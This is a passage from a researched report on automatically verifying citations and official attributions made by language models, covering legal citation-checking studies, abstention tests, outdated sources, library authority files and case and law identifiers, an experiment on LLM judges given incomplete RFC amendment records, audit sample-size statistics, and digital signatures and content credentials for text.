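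The table gives the share of planted or model-written errors that each system found. The best-known result comes from GPT-5 working as an agent. It could take up to 30 steps per excerpt and tracked which citations it had confirmed, rejected or not yet resolved. The second system is Claude Code, a commercial agent, running on Claude Opus 4.8.

| Type of error | How the researchers produced it | GPT-5 agent (%) | Claude Code (%) |
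|---|---|---|---|
| Nonexistent case | Made-up volume, reporter and page | 100 | 94 |
| Wrong case name | Name or reference taken from another real case | 100 | 84 |
| Wrong page | Another page of the same opinion | 53 | 4 |
| Misquotation | One or two words replaced with synonyms | 95 | 72 |
| Misrepresented content | Altered holding, or a holding a model had stated wrongly | 83 | 66 |
| All types | | 84.4 | 62.8 |

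Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* explains that a database lookup can catch the first two types of error, but the other three require the text of the opinion. Results differed between these two groups. GPT-5 missed about one in six cases of misrepresented content, the type closest to a misreported official position.

Searching helped a great deal. Without tools, GPT-5 found 58% of the errors. With them, it sometimes repeated a failed search instead of drawing a conclusion, and running out of steps caused 37% of the misses the researchers analysed. Some failures had more to do with the sources than with the model. About a fifth of the opinions that the agents retrieved had no usable text or no page numbers, because commercial publishers control much of the official page numbering.

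Gaps in the archive also produced false alarms. The test included 132 genuine citations that were missing from CourtListener. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 66% of them as errors, GPT-5 25% and Claude Code 11%. The better systems looked for other evidence, such as a later judgment that cited the same case. A checker for official positions would face the same problem whenever an agency's archive is incomplete, since a missing document may exist but not be online.

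The GPT-5 agent also found more than ten mistakes that lawyers had made in the original briefs, including the misspelling of *Plyler v. Doe* as "Plyer v. Doe".

### Most flags can be wrong even when the checker is good

The GPT-5 agent found 84.4% of the errors, but its overall score was only 55.0%. This score, called F1, combines two measures. Recall is the share of errors that the checker finds. Precision here means the share of its flags that are right, which is different from ALCE's citation precision. The formula is

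F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).

Solving it for precision gives

precision = F1 × recall ÷ (2 × recall − F1) = 0.550 × 0.844 ÷ (1.688 − 0.550) ≈ 0.41.

Liu and colleagues report the same figure, 40.8%, which means about six in ten flags were false alarms. Claude Code found fewer errors, but 76.1% of its flags were right, which gave it the best F1 score in the study, 68.8%.

The share of a checker's flags that are correct also falls when errors are rarer, because there are fewer errors to find and more good citations to flag by mistake. In the full dataset, 1,107 of 4,499 citations (24.6%) were bad, but the rate for GPT-5.1 was 6.57%.

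Liu and colleagues scored pieces of flagged text rather than whole citations, and one citation can supply several pieces, such as its reference number and a quotation. The estimate below of the effect's size is therefore based on three assumptions: each flagged piece counts as one citation, the test excerpts had the same share of bad citations as the full dataset, and the agent would be equally likely to flag a good citation in either setting.

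| Per 1,000 citations | Test dataset | At GPT-5.1's error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Bad citations | 246 | 66 |
| Bad citations flagged (84.4%) | 208 | 55 |
| Good citations | 754 | 934 |
| Good citations flagged (40%) | 301 | 373 |
| Share of flags that are right | 41% | 13% |

The 40% in the fourth row follows from the precision. If 208 correct flags are 40.8% of all flags, there are about 509 flags, of which 301 are wrong, and 301 is 40% of 754.

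The 13% is rough because the 6.57% covers only nonexistent and misnamed cases, and the agent found all of those in the test. With perfect recall, 15% of flags would be correct. Including misquoted and misrepresented cases would increase the number of bad citations and raise that share further. By the same method, the share of Claude Code's flags that are correct would fall from 76% to about 41%.

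Verma counts whole citations, which avoids the problem of units. GPT-5.4 with reasoning caught 59.8% of the wrong pages in court opinions and flagged 13.1% of the valid citations. At those rates, if 6.57% of a document's citations pointed to the wrong page, about 24% of the model's flags would be correct.

Such a checker can still save work. In the example with 66 bad citations, the GPT-5 agent flags 429 of the 1,000 citations, and only about 10 of the 571 it leaves unflagged are bad. Someone with limited time should therefore read the flagged ones first. But most of the flagged citations are correct, so a court that treated each flag as proof of an error would sanction many lawyers who had cited correctly.

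### Declining to name a source

A checker examines an attribution after a model has made it. Alternatively, the model can abstain when no available source fits. Demir tested abstention in *Commit or Abstain?* with 5,314 questions. Each used an excerpt from a US court opinion that cites another case, with the explanation of what that case held left out. The model had to pick the missing holding from five real ones.

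In 1,670 of the questions, Demir replaced the correct holding with a similar one from another case. Every question also had a sixth option, that none of the holdings applied. One excerpt concerned a court's refusal to create a remedy that looked fairer in hindsight. All six generative models chose the substitute, a holding about remedies that a party had not sought in time.

When the right holding was missing, these models still chose a wrong one in 38% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) to 86% (GPT-4o-mini) of cases, as one would expect from training that rewards guessing. In a pilot, GPT-6 Luna also stated its confidence, which averaged 91% for its wrong choices. Treating answers with a stated confidence below 90% as abstentions reduced the wrong choices, but finding a suitable threshold requires questions with known answers.

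Most of the six models were small and inexpensive, and those with adjustable reasoning ran at the lowest setting. Larger models given time to reason may abstain more reliably, though Demir cites earlier work in which training for reasoning sometimes made abstention worse. The test did not give the models the cited opinion, so it measures whether they can recognize without the source that an attribution does not fit.

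Demir also tested four decision models, a newer type of system that returns a probability for each option instead of writing text. The most cautious, TypeSafe's Jev, still chose a holding in 30% of the cases where none of the options was correct. It also abstained in 26% of the cases where the correct holding was among the options, while the generative models did so in at most 8%.

Combining the two types worked better than either alone. Demir accepted Gemini's answer only when Perplexity's decision model gave the same one, and sent the rest to a person. These are the results on the 3,720 questions set aside for this comparison:

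| Outcome | Gemini alone (%) | Only when both agree (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong citation | 18.4 | 9.4 |
| Needless review (the right holding was available) | 3.0 | 12.7 |
| Correct | 78.5 | 78.0 |

Whether this is worthwhile depends on how bad each mistake is. If a wrong citation is *k* times as bad as a needless review, the total harm per 100 questions, measured in needless reviews, is 18.4*k* + 3.0 for Gemini alone and 9.4*k* + 12.7 for the pair. The pair does less harm once *k* is above about 1.1. Since a wrong citation can lead to a fine and a needless review takes a few minutes, most lawyers would presumably accept the trade. However, a person would have to review more than 12.7% of the questions, because that figure leaves out the ones the system was right to hold back.

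Different models seldom invent the same paper, so agreement between them can also help detect invented sources. Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, collected 69,557 academic references from ten models. The models' fabrication rates ranged from 11% to 57%, but when at least three models cited the same work, it was real 95.6% of the time.

This reasoning is weaker for official positions, because models that learned from the same inaccurate articles may well make the same mistake about a real institution. For example, three models could all wrongly credit WHO with JECFA's work. The study by Ding and colleagues somewhat supports this worry, since its two judges agreed with each other far more than with people.

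### A supported claim from a replaced source

A checker that correctly judges whether a source supports a claim can still pass an outdated answer. For example, German tenants have been able to object to a notice of termination by email since January 2025. If someone asks about the current rule and a model answers that the objection needs a handwritten signature, citing the old provision, the checker can pass the answer because the cited provision supports it.

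| Date of the question | Cited text supports the claim? | Answer correct? |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | Yes | Yes |
| February 2025 | Yes | No |

The claim and the cited text are the same before and after the law changed, so a checker that receives only those two texts cannot distinguish a correct answer from an outdated one. A stronger model would have the same problem unless its training data happened to include the change.

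None of the tests of legal citations above closes this gap. None of PARCEL's three labels covers a claim supported by a decision that a later court has overruled. Liu and colleagues note that CourtListener does not show whether a precedent is still good law, so an agent that reads the right opinion may not learn that it is no longer valid. Demir lists overruled cases among the kinds of missing authority that *Commit or Abstain?* did not test.

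*CaseFacts* (2026) labels 6,294 legal claims as supported, refuted or overruled. Models with unrestricted web search did worse on it than models answering from memory, because the searches returned precedents that were irrelevant or lacked authority.

The cryptocurrency study shows why whether claims are supported and whether they are up to date need separate scores. Eswaran and colleagues counted unsupported claims with their checker, then used a second classifier to find answers with outdated information or no clear date. Of the five models tested, Qwen 235B had the highest share of answers with date problems, 17%, although only 1.8% of its claims had no support in the retrieved data. GPT-5.2 had nearly the same rate of unsupported claims, 1.6%, but date problems in only 4.5% of its answers. The data come from a company that builds such systems, and cryptocurrency prices change much faster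 than laws, so the rates do not carry over to official positions.

A checker can catch a stale attribution only if it also has the date the question concerns and the period during which the cited text applied. That period usually has to come from an outside source, such as an amendment record, because an old provision rarely includes a notice that a new one has replaced it.

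## Authority files, identifiers and amendment records

A text often lacks the information needed to check who issued it and whether it applied on a given date. Libraries keep authority files that record institutions' name changes. Courts and publishers assign identifiers to judgments and laws, and some institutions list which of their documents replaced which earlier ones. With a complete list, a simple lookup can show whether a document is still in force. But an experiment with internet standards showed that an incomplete list can make a language model worse at noticing an outdated source.

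### What an authority record contains

A library may hold books by one court under its full name, its initials and a dozen translations. Authority control gives the court a single record with one preferred name, called the heading, and lists the other names under it. The National Diet Library's *国際司法裁判所* (1980), the Japanese national library's record for the International Court of Justice (ICJ), is a short example:

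| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Identifier | 00566437 |
| Type | Corporate name |
| Heading | 国際司法裁判所 |
| Variant names | ICJ; International Court of Justice |
| Sources for the name | A Japanese edition of the UN Charter and the Court's Statute; a dictionary |
| Dates | Created 20 June 1980; last updated 30 January 2018 |

Records also contain cross references. The Library of Congress' *2XX-3XX*, a guide to coding them, describes two kinds. A "see" reference leads from a name the catalogue does not use to the one it does, for example from the initials of a Brazilian industry association to its full name. A "see also" reference links two headings in use, and a one-letter code can show how they are related, with *a* for an earlier name, *b* for a later name and *t* for the immediate parent body.

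When a body changes its name, cataloguers normally keep the old heading and create a new one. Princeton University Library's *NACO*, a set of instructions for cataloguers, describes separate, linked records for the earlier and later names. The Library of Congress guide gives the example of the Criminal Records Section of Missouri's highway patrol, which became the Criminal Records Division. A report by the Section stays under the Section's name, and the link leads readers to later reports by the Division. If the library overwrote the old name, its catalogue would credit the Division with reports from before the Division existed.

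Overwriting would be even worse when a body splits. *510 SEE ALSO TRACING*, a cataloguing rule from the United Nations library, links the heading for Czechoslovakia to two later headings, the Czech Republic and Slovakia, but a statement that Czechoslovakia made at the UN belongs to neither successor.

The Library of Congress lists works about Ceylon under the country's later name, Sri Lanka. It keeps "Ceylon" as a separate heading for works that Ceylon's government issued, with a link to the later name. A system that reports official positions needs the same distinction so that it can use "Sri Lanka" when discussing the country's history but attribute a 1960 government declaration to "Ceylon".

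Parent links could also help prevent the common error of crediting a committee's work to the organization above it. A record for IARC that links to WHO as its parent would show that the two are connected but distinct. Many records lack this link, though, because the Library of Congress treats the code for parent bodies as optional and suggests it mainly for archives.

### VIAF and ISNI

Each national library has its own headings and numbers. The Virtual International Authority File (VIAF) compares the libraries' records and groups those that seem to describe the same person or body. According to *Authoris* (2014), the comparison uses the libraries' catalogues of publications as well as their authority files. VIAF's entry for the International Court of Justice, number 161061724, combines headings from libraries in countries including Latvia and Japan and lists 242 alternative forms of the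 name.

The same page gives the Court's International Standard Name Identifier (ISNI), 0000 0001 2375 3134. ISNIs identify people and organizations, and publishers and others outside libraries can use them too. A program can calculate the final character from the other fifteen, so it can catch most mistyped or invented numbers. The calculation can't show whether a valid number is attached to the right body.

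A system that stores one of these numbers with every statement can recognize that *Cour internationale de justice* and *Corte Internacional de Justicia* refer to the same court. But some names are grouped incorrectly. VIAF's entry for *European Coal and Steel Community. Court of Justice*, the predecessor of today's EU court, includes the Dutch heading *Hof van Justitie (gebouw)*, which refers to a building.

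VIAF's entry for the present Court of Justice of the European Union, *Union européenne. Cour de justice*, has a subtler problem. Two of its headings, one Slovak and one Catalan, give the court's earlier name, as the court of the European Communities. Yet the entry also lists the present court's Slovak and Catalan names as related but separate headings. It appears that libraries in both languages kept the old and new names apart and VIAF then put the old ones in the entry for the new court. A program that used only the VIAF number would lose the distinction.

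Authority records can also become outdated. ONKI, a Finnish vocabulary service, has a copy of the entry for the Court of Justice of the European Union from EuroVoc, the EU's multilingual thesaurus. The copy describes the institution as consisting of three courts, but one of them, the Civil Service Tribunal, closed in 2016.

### Courts that are easy to confuse

Authority files are most useful for institutions whose names or initials overlap. These four courts are typical:

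| Court | Seat | What it mainly does | Source of confusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Court of Justice (ICJ) | The Hague | Settles disputes between states and gives advisory opinions | Shares its initials with the International Commission of Jurists |
| International Criminal Court (ICC) | The Hague | Tries individuals for crimes such as genocide | Shares its initials with the International Chamber of Commerce |
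| Court of Justice of the European Union | Luxembourg | Interprets EU law | Often called the "European Court of Justice" or just "the European court" |
| European Court of Human Rights | Strasbourg | Hears complaints under the European Convention on Human Rights | Also called "the European court", but not an EU body |

The Japanese names of the International Criminal Court (ICC) and the International Court of Justice (ICJ) differ by only two of their seven characters. The National Diet Library's *国際刑事裁判所* (2007) gives the ICC its own number, 01104549. The Digital Europa Thesaurus' *International Criminal Court* (2021) also includes a warning not to confuse the ICC with the ICJ or with the earlier tribunals for Rwanda and the former Yugoslavia. Such a warning would be easy to add to a model's input.

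Initials are harder, because a correct lookup can return several bodies. VIAF has an entry for the *International Commission of Jurists (1952- )*, a non-governmental organization based in Geneva that regularly comments on court rulings, so a sentence that begins "The ICJ condemned" may report the view of an advocacy group rather than the International Court of Justice. VIAF also lists the *International Chamber of Commerce*, a business organization that runs an arbitration body called the International Court of Arbitration, so even "the ICC court" could mean either that body or the International Criminal Court.

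Matching part of a name is risky too. The National Library of Israel has a record titled *Coalition for the International Criminal Court*, for a campaign group whose name contains the court's full name. A program that searched for "International Criminal Court" and took the first result could attribute the group's demands to the court.

A cautious system would compare the complete name with the headings and variants in the file. If exactly one record matched, it would store that record's identifier. If several matched, it would look for other evidence, such as the city or type of document, or ask the user. It would often have to do this for "the European court", since a variant list cannot show which court a speaker meant.

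### How to read a case identifier

Judgments have identifiers too. Before the European Case Law Identifier (ECLI), each database gave the same ruling its own number, as the European e-Justice Portal's *European Case Law Identifier (ECLI)* explains. An ECLI has five parts, separated by colons. ECLI:EU:C:2014:317 breaks down as follows:

| Part | Meaning |
|---|---|
| ECLI | The type of identifier |
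| EU | A court of the European Union |
| C | The Court of Justice; T would mean the General Court |
| 2014 | The year of the decision |
| 317 | The 317th ECLI assigned for that court in that year |

ECLI:EU:C:2014:317 identifies the Court of Justice of the European Union's 2014 judgment in *Google Spain SL and Google Inc. v Agencia Española de Protección de Datos*, on whether people can ask a search engine to remove links to personal information about them. The "EU" in the code shows that the judgment is not from the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg, whose identifiers begin ECLI:CE:ECHR (CE stands for the Council of Europe).

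An ECLI does not show what kind of document it identifies. In many cases before the Court of Justice, an Advocate General first publishes an opinion recommending how the Court should rule. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Case names and citations*, these opinions also receive ECLIs. The opinion in *Google Spain* has the identifier ECLI:EU:C:2013:424, which has the same "EU" and "C" as the judgment's.

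A summary that mistakes an Advocate General's opinion for the Court's judgment could report the opposite of the ruling, even if it cites the right case and the right court's website. For example, Advocate General Niilo Jääskinen advised, in conclusions reproduced in the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights' *CJEU* entry, that a search engine is generally not responsible, as a "controller", for personal data on the pages it indexes. He also found no right to make a search engine stop indexing lawfully published information. In May 2014, however, the Court held that the search engine is a controller and must sometimes remove links to such information.

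The judgment and the opinion also share a case number, C-131/12, so it can't be used to tell them apart. Its last two digits can mislead, because they give the year the case reached the Court, not the year of the decision. The EU's CELEX number does show the type of document. The judgment's number is 62012CJ0131, where "CJ" means a judgment of the Court of Justice, and the opinion's has "CC" in the same position.

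Since January 2023 the Court has given many cases fictitious names, which a computer generates by combining syllables at random. A checker that searches for a party by that name might find nobody and wrongly conclude that a model invented the case.

Anyone can enter an ECLI on the European e-Justice Portal and see the details of the decision, if the portal has them. A failed search proves little, because each member state decides which of its courts use the system and whether to cover older decisions.

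### Versions of laws and the later history of cases

A law needs one identifier for the act and another for the version, and the European Legislation Identifier (ELI) can supply both. For the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the central part of the ELI is *reg/2016/679*, meaning regulation 679 of 2016. Adding *oj* identifies the text in the Official Journal, where the EU publishes its laws. Adding a date instead identifies a consolidated version, which combines the act with its amendments and corrections up to that date. Consolidated texts are convenient but have no legal effect, so a lawyer would quote from the Official Journal.

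A point-in-time version is the text in force on a particular day. Finding it requires the relevant date. The GDPR appeared in the Official Journal on 4 May 2016 and entered into force that month, but it has applied only since 25 May 2018. Until then, the older Directive 95/46 governed. A system should therefore use the directive to answer a question about a company's duties in 2017, even though the regulation was already in force.

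Questions often involve several provisions, each with its own history. Prior and colleagues wrote one of their three sets of questions on German law so that each answer would require more than one provision. A system that found the right version of the main provision could still combine it with the wrong version of another.

A citator labels how later decisions treated a case, so it serves as a partial amendment record for court decisions. Shepard's, the best-known American citator, dates from 1873. Its labels are harder to apply than an entry such as "replaced", because a later court may reject one point of a decision and leave the rest intact. A warning symbol beside the name of a case is therefore a reason to investigate, and does not necessarily mean that the whole decision has lost its authority.

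*Google Spain* shows why a system may need both a citator and a legislation record. No court has overruled the judgment, but the GDPR has replaced the directive it interpreted. EU courts still draw on its reasoning under the new law. An accurate summary would say that the Court ruled in 2014 under Directive 95/46 and would cite the GDPR for the current right to erasure.

### Few tests of language models on authority work

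Entity matching means identifying records that describe the same thing, and researchers have tested language models on it for several years. *Entity Matching using Large Language Models* (2023) compared OpenAI's models and open models with older matching systems, using data such as product listings from Walmart and Amazon. *Match, Compare, or Select?* (2024) examined ways of posing the problem, such as asking the model whether two records match or having it select from a list of candidates. *Structure-Guided Entity Resolution* (2026) trained models to match people's names in companies' customer identity records.

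Few studies, and possibly none, seem to have tested language models on library authority files. Commercial results on matching product listings don't transfer easily, because two listings either describe the same product or they don't, whereas two names in an authority file may belong to a body and its predecessor, or to a committee and its parent. A model that answered "same" for such pairs would merge bodies that authority control is meant to keep separate.

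VIAF's source records would make a good test. Researchers could show a model two headings with the cross references removed and ask whether they name the same body, an earlier and a later body, a body and its parent, or unrelated bodies. The ICJ and its predecessor, the Permanent Court of International Justice, would make a suitable pair, since VIAF gives them separate entries. Researchers would have to use the libraries' own cross references as the answer key, because VIAF's groupings contain errors.

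### What happens when an amendment record has gaps

Giving a checker an amendment record is the obvious way to help it recognize outdated sources. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* tested what happens when that record is incomplete, using Requests for Comments (RFCs), the numbered documents that define internet standards. Their publisher, the RFC Editor, records which RFC replaced which, so the researchers had a reliable answer key without labeling anything themselves.

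They selected 48 replacements and built four types of test item around each. One of the replacements was RFC 2821, which defined the email protocol SMTP until RFC 5321 replaced it in October 2008. The years in these examples are illustrative:

| Item | Question | Answer to check | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault | As of 2010, which document specifies SMTP? | RFC 2821 | No, it had been replaced |
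| Successor | As of 2010, which document specifies SMTP? | RFC 5321 | Yes |
| Earlier date | As of 2005, which document specifies SMTP? | RFC 2821 | Yes |
| Update only | As of 2020, which document specifies the RPKI-to-Router protocol? | RFC 6810 | Yes, RFC 8210 updated it without replacing it |

The last three items detect checkers that use shortcuts. A checker that flags every old document will fail the earlier-date item, and one that flags an answer whenever a newer document exists will fail the update-only item. In a pilot, the open model Qwen 2.5 32B caught 42 of 48 faults but also rejected 43 of 48 correct answers about earlier dates. Adding two worked examples to the prompt reduced those false rejections to 5.

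The main experiment used Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.5 and the smaller open model Gemma 4 26B, all of which now have newer versions. Each model saw the question, the answer, and the title, date and abstract of both documents. The researchers had removed sentences stating that one document replaced the other, so the models had to infer this. They counted a fault as caught only if the model gave the cited document's replacement as the reason.

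With a correct line from the amendment record, the models caught 47 or 48 of the 48 faults. A simple lookup would have caught all 48. The record also reduced false alarms on the 48 update-only items, from between 6 and 9 per model to 4 for Claude and none for three other models.

The researchers then removed half the replacements from the record. For the 24 affected documents, the record now listed the replaced RFC as "in force". The models still had both texts in front of them. This table shows how many of those 24 faults each model caught under different conditions:

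| Model | Texts only | Record: "in force" | Record: "no replacement recorded" | Record as an unverified note | Record with a warning of gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 6 | 18 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 10 | 24 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 11 | 17 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 5 |

Gemini went from catching nearly all the faults to catching one. It passed the other 23 answers without comment, and the other models also missed most of their faults silently. In the SMTP item, which was typical, Gemini and Claude both caught the fault from the texts, missed it when the record listed RFC 2821 as in force, and caught it again when the prompt described the record as unverified or incomplete.

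False information alone does not explain the drop. "No replacement recorded" was a true statement about the damaged record, yet it restored few of the lost catches. The researchers consider three explanations. The models may have relied on the record because nothing in the prompt suggested it might be incomplete. They may have given it more weight because it was short and explicit, while the texts required some inference. Or they may have treated it as a given in the question rather than as evidence to weigh.

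The results with the warnings favour the first explanation for Gemini, GPT-5.5 and Claude. The line from the record was just as short and explicit as before, but these models relied more on the texts once the warnings gave a reason to doubt it. Claude's improvement of eight items was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Gemma improved little, so its behaviour may have another cause.

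In a follow-up, the researchers let the models report a conflict between the record and the texts. Gemini did so for 14 of the 24 faults, which suggests that it had often detected the problem earlier but had no suitable way to report it. GPT-5.5 reported two conflicts, while Gemma 3 and Claude reported none.

The warnings also increased false alarms on the 48 update-only items. GPT-5.5 made none when the damaged record was listed as authoritative, 10 when it was described as an unverified note, and 8 when the prompt included a warning about gaps. Gemini went from none to 4 and 6, and Claude from 4 to 9 and 7. The rates with warnings are close to those with the texts alone, so the models seem to have switched from relying on the record to relying on the texts, without weighing the two for each document.

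Some of these false alarms are debatable. For example, all four models flagged RFC 6810 in the texts-only condition, and RFC 8210 defines a newer version of the same protocol. A reader who asked which document specifies the protocol might well want the newer one, even though the publisher still lists the older one as in force.

The drop appeared again when the researchers removed a different random half of the links. Gemini's catches fell from 22 of 24 to 4, GPT-5.5's from 24 to 10, Claude's from 19 to 12 and Gemma's from 17 to 0. Half of the missing links were the same in both draws, so this checks the first result but is not an independent replication. In the pilot, which used another set of missing links, Claude had kept 10 of its 11 catches, so the ranking of the models could easily change with other documents.

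Faults may also be easier to catch from the texts of RFCs than from those of other documents, because a new RFC usually repeats much of the old one's abstract and the models seem to have used this similarity as a clue. When the two titles differed, GPT-5.5 caught 13 of 15 faults from the texts, Claude caught 7 and Gemma caught 2. Faults could be harder to catch when a safety agency replaces a guideline with a completely rewritten one. Gaps in real records are also unlikely to be random, because the newest amendments are often added last.

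### Keeping the lookup and the model apart

The results suggest another arrangement, which the study did not test as a complete system. A program looks up the cited document in the amendment record, a model reads the two texts without seeing the record, and the system flags the answer if either finds a replacement. Combining the study's counts gives an estimate of how this would have worked. Each cell shows the faults caught out of 48, followed in brackets by the false alarms on the 48 update-only items:

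| Model | Incomplete record in the prompt | Same record with a warning | Separate lookup and reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 25 (0) | 46 (6) | 47 (6) |
| GPT-5.5 | 33 (0) | 47 (8) | 47 (8) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 33 (4) | 41 (7) | 41 (9) |
| Gemma 4 26B | 23 (0) | 29 (1) | 37 (6) |

The lookup found 24 of the faults caught in the last column, and the model found the rest. For the three larger models, separation does about as well as the warning. For Gemma, it catches eight more faults than the warning but raises five more false alarms. Separation also gives a reviewer more information, because a flag from the lookup identifies the replacement and its date, while a flag from the model alone means that the record may have a gap.

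This arrangement still depends on a reasonably good record. The researchers first developed their test on Indian rules for rooftop solar power, using an amendment record that an AI system had extracted from the documents. That record had gaps and wrong links, and the answer key failed their quality checks, so they used the case only as an illustration. A wrong link would make the lookup reject a document that is still in force, and the model could not overrule that rejection in a system that accepts a flag from either the lookup or the model.

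### How to audit one institution

The same four items can test a chatbot or checker on the documents of a single agency. In this invented example, a food agency's Notice 14 (2019) limited a preservative to 50 milligrams per kilogram, and Notice 31 (2025) replaced that limit with one of 30. The agency's Notice 8 (2018) covers labels, and Notice 22 (2023) changed only the rule on letter size in Notice 8.

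| Item | Question | Answer for a checker to assess | Right verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault | What was the limit on 1 March 2026? | 50 mg/kg, citing Notice 14 | Reject: replaced |
| Successor | What was the limit on 1 March 2026? | 30 mg/kg, citing Notice 31 | Accept |
| Earlier date | What was the limit on 1 March 2022? | 50 mg/kg, citing Notice 14 | Accept |
| Update only | Which notice required labels on 1 March 2026? | Notice 8 | Accept |

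To test a chatbot, the auditor asks the questions without supplying an answer. The fault and successor items then become the same question, and an answer of 50 is stale.

An audit could proceed as follows:

1. List the agency's documents, with the exact body that issued each one and the dates it applied. An authority file can help with former names.
2. Draw replacements and updates at random from the list. Choosing well-known documents would probably make the system look better than it is.
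3. Have someone who knows the agency's rules confirm the right answer to every question from the official texts.
4. Run a checker three times: without the record, with the complete record, and with half of the links removed.
5. Count a fault as caught only if the checker gives the right reason. In the RFC study, Gemini raised some objection to 22 of the 48 correct answers that cited the successor, but none of those objections was about whether the document was in force.

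The auditor could also test for errors about the issuing body by adding an answer that wrongly credits Notice 31 to the agency's parent ministry. The study did not test this error, but the same principle applies. A matching answer that names the correct body would show whether the checker distinguishes the two or rejects both.

### How many questions an audit needs

Suppose that a chatbot answers 200 randomly chosen questions and gets 24 wrong, an error rate of 12%. Another 200 questions would probably give a slightly different rate. The usual estimate of the uncertainty is

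margin = 1.96 × √(*p* × (1 − *p*) ÷ *n*) = 1.96 × √(0.12 × 0.88 ÷ 200) ≈ 0.045,

where *p* is the observed error rate and *n* the number of questions. The 95% range is therefore about 7.5% to 16.5%. If auditors repeated the exercise many times, about 95% of the ranges they calculated this way would contain the true rate. A slightly more accurate method, the Wilson interval, gives 8.2% to 17.2%. Halving the margin would take about four times as many questions.

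The formula fails when the auditor finds no errors, because it gives a margin of zero. Suppose an auditor checks 60 documents that an amendment record lists as in force and finds that none has been replaced. If the true share of replaced documents were *p*, the chance of finding none in 60 would be (1 − *p*)⁶⁰. That chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 4.9%, so the record could still be wrong about almost one document in twenty. Dividing 3 by the number of documents checked gives approximately this upper limit. To bring the limit down to 1%, the auditor would have to check about 300 documents without finding an error.

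These calculations assume that the questions are independent, but four questions about the same notice are not. If a chatbot has never encountered Notice 31, it may get several questions about it wrong for the same reason. Suppose the 200 questions come from 50 notices, and results for questions about the same notice have a correlation of 0.5. The 200 questions then provide about as much information as 200 ÷ (1 + 3 × 0.5) = 80 independent ones, and the range for a 12% error rate widens to roughly 5% to 19%. Adding more notices would improve the estimate more than adding more questions about the same ones.

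An overall error rate can also hide the most important result. In a test of 200 items, 50 of each type, a checker that made 24 errors, all on outdated answers, would have an overall error rate of 12% but would have missed 48% of the outdated answers. An audit should therefore report each type separately, even though the uncertainty range is wider for 50 items than for the full set.

To compare two versions of a system, an auditor should give both the same questions and count the answers that changed from right to wrong and from wrong to right. If a new prompt corrected five answers and spoiled none, a result at least that one-sided would occur by chance about 6% of the time (2 × 0.5⁵). With six corrected and none spoiled, the figure falls to about 3%. In the RFC study, 24 faults per comparison were easily enough to detect Gemini's collapse but too few to show whether the milder wording of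 the record had helped a little.

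## Signed sources, traceable claims and direct queries to official data

Several newer proposals address the limits of an amendment record, which does not show whether a copy of a text is genuine, where a sentence in a summary came from, or whether a model used the document it cites. Another proposal, so far mainly for statistics, has the model request a figure from an official database instead of writing the figure itself.

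### How a digital signature works

A digital signature lets a reader check who issued a file and whether anyone has changed it since. It takes four steps.

1. The publisher runs the file through a hash function, a calculation that turns a file of any length into a short code. With a common function, SHA-256, the code for "hello" begins 2cf24dba and the code for "Hello" begins 185f8db3, so changing even one letter gives a completely different result.
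2. The publisher combines this code, the hash, with a secret number called a private key. The result is the signature.
3. A reader's software hashes its own copy of the file and uses the publisher's public key to check that the signature fits.
4. A certificate from a trusted organization confirms that the public key belongs to the publisher.

To see why this works with small numbers, suppose a document's hash is 4, the private key is 7 and the public key is 3, and after every calculation we keep only the remainder from dividing by 33. The publisher computes 4⁷ = 16,384, which leaves 16, and publishes 16 as the signature. A reader computes 16³ = 4,096, which leaves 4, the hash of the document. If someone had altered the document so that its hash was 5, the reader's result of 4 would not match it. Real keys of this type have hundreds of digits, so nobody can practically work out the private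 key from the public one.

### Signed law

The EU signs its laws in this way. Since 1 July 2013, only the text in the electronic Official Journal has counted as authentic EU legislation, according to the Publications Office of the EU's *Legal notice*. Anyone can check an edition with CheckLex, a free online tool. A successful check guarantees that the edition is authentic and unchanged since it was signed, according to the Publications Office's *Official Journal electronic signature verification*.

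The signature check does not cover later changes to the law, so a 2014 regulation that the EU has since repealed will still pass. An act containing an error that a later corrigendum fixed will also pass, because both documents are genuine. Valid signatures on both would not have helped the models in Gracia's test choose between an act and its correction.

The EU occasionally replaces an edition of the Journal. According to EUR-Lex, the Publications Office must issue a new version with a notice if a court decision or data protection rules require it to remove information. A copy saved earlier should still carry a valid signature. The guarantee also does not cover consolidated texts.

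### Content credentials for text

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group, publishes a standard for attaching a signed history, called a manifest, to a file. The manifest can state who made the file and with what tools. According to C2PA's *Content Credentials*, trust in a manifest depends on who signed it, so the reader must still decide whether to believe the signer.

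Manifests are usually embedded in image and video files. Text is harder because people copy it without the file. Version 2.4 of the standard has three methods for text, and *Reference implementation for embedding C2PA manifests in text using Unicode variation selectors*, a package on PyPI, implements all three. A web page can contain the manifest or link to it in its code, and a structured file such as source code can hold it in a comment. For plain text, the software encodes the manifest as invisible characters that survive copying and pasting.

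The C2PA standard reserves the last method for cases where no other is feasible, according to Docs.rs' *c2pa_unstructured_text*. Unicode's *Embedded metadata in plain text* objects that C2PA uses valid characters in a way that breaks the rules of the Unicode Standard, which defines how computers represent text.

In late 2026, the format and software for signing text exist, but no one seems to have published a trial of whether signed sources reduce the errors that models make about official positions. There is also a practical obstacle, because a retrieval system typically extracts a page's text and cuts it into passages before passing any of it to a model. A signature on the whole page cannot confirm a single passage, because the passage has a different hash. The system would have to check the signature when it collects the page and store the result with every passage.

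A valid signature on a model's answer proves only which company's software wrote it, not that the answer is accurate. If a chatbot credits JECFA's limit for aspartame to WHO, the signature on that answer is still valid.

### Summaries built from traceable claims

A signature covers a source document, but most errors in this field arise when a model summarizes one. *Attributable by Construction* (Guan, June 2026) proposes CAMS, a method for linking each sentence of a summary to the exact source words it is based on. CAMS is designed for summaries of several documents on the same subject.

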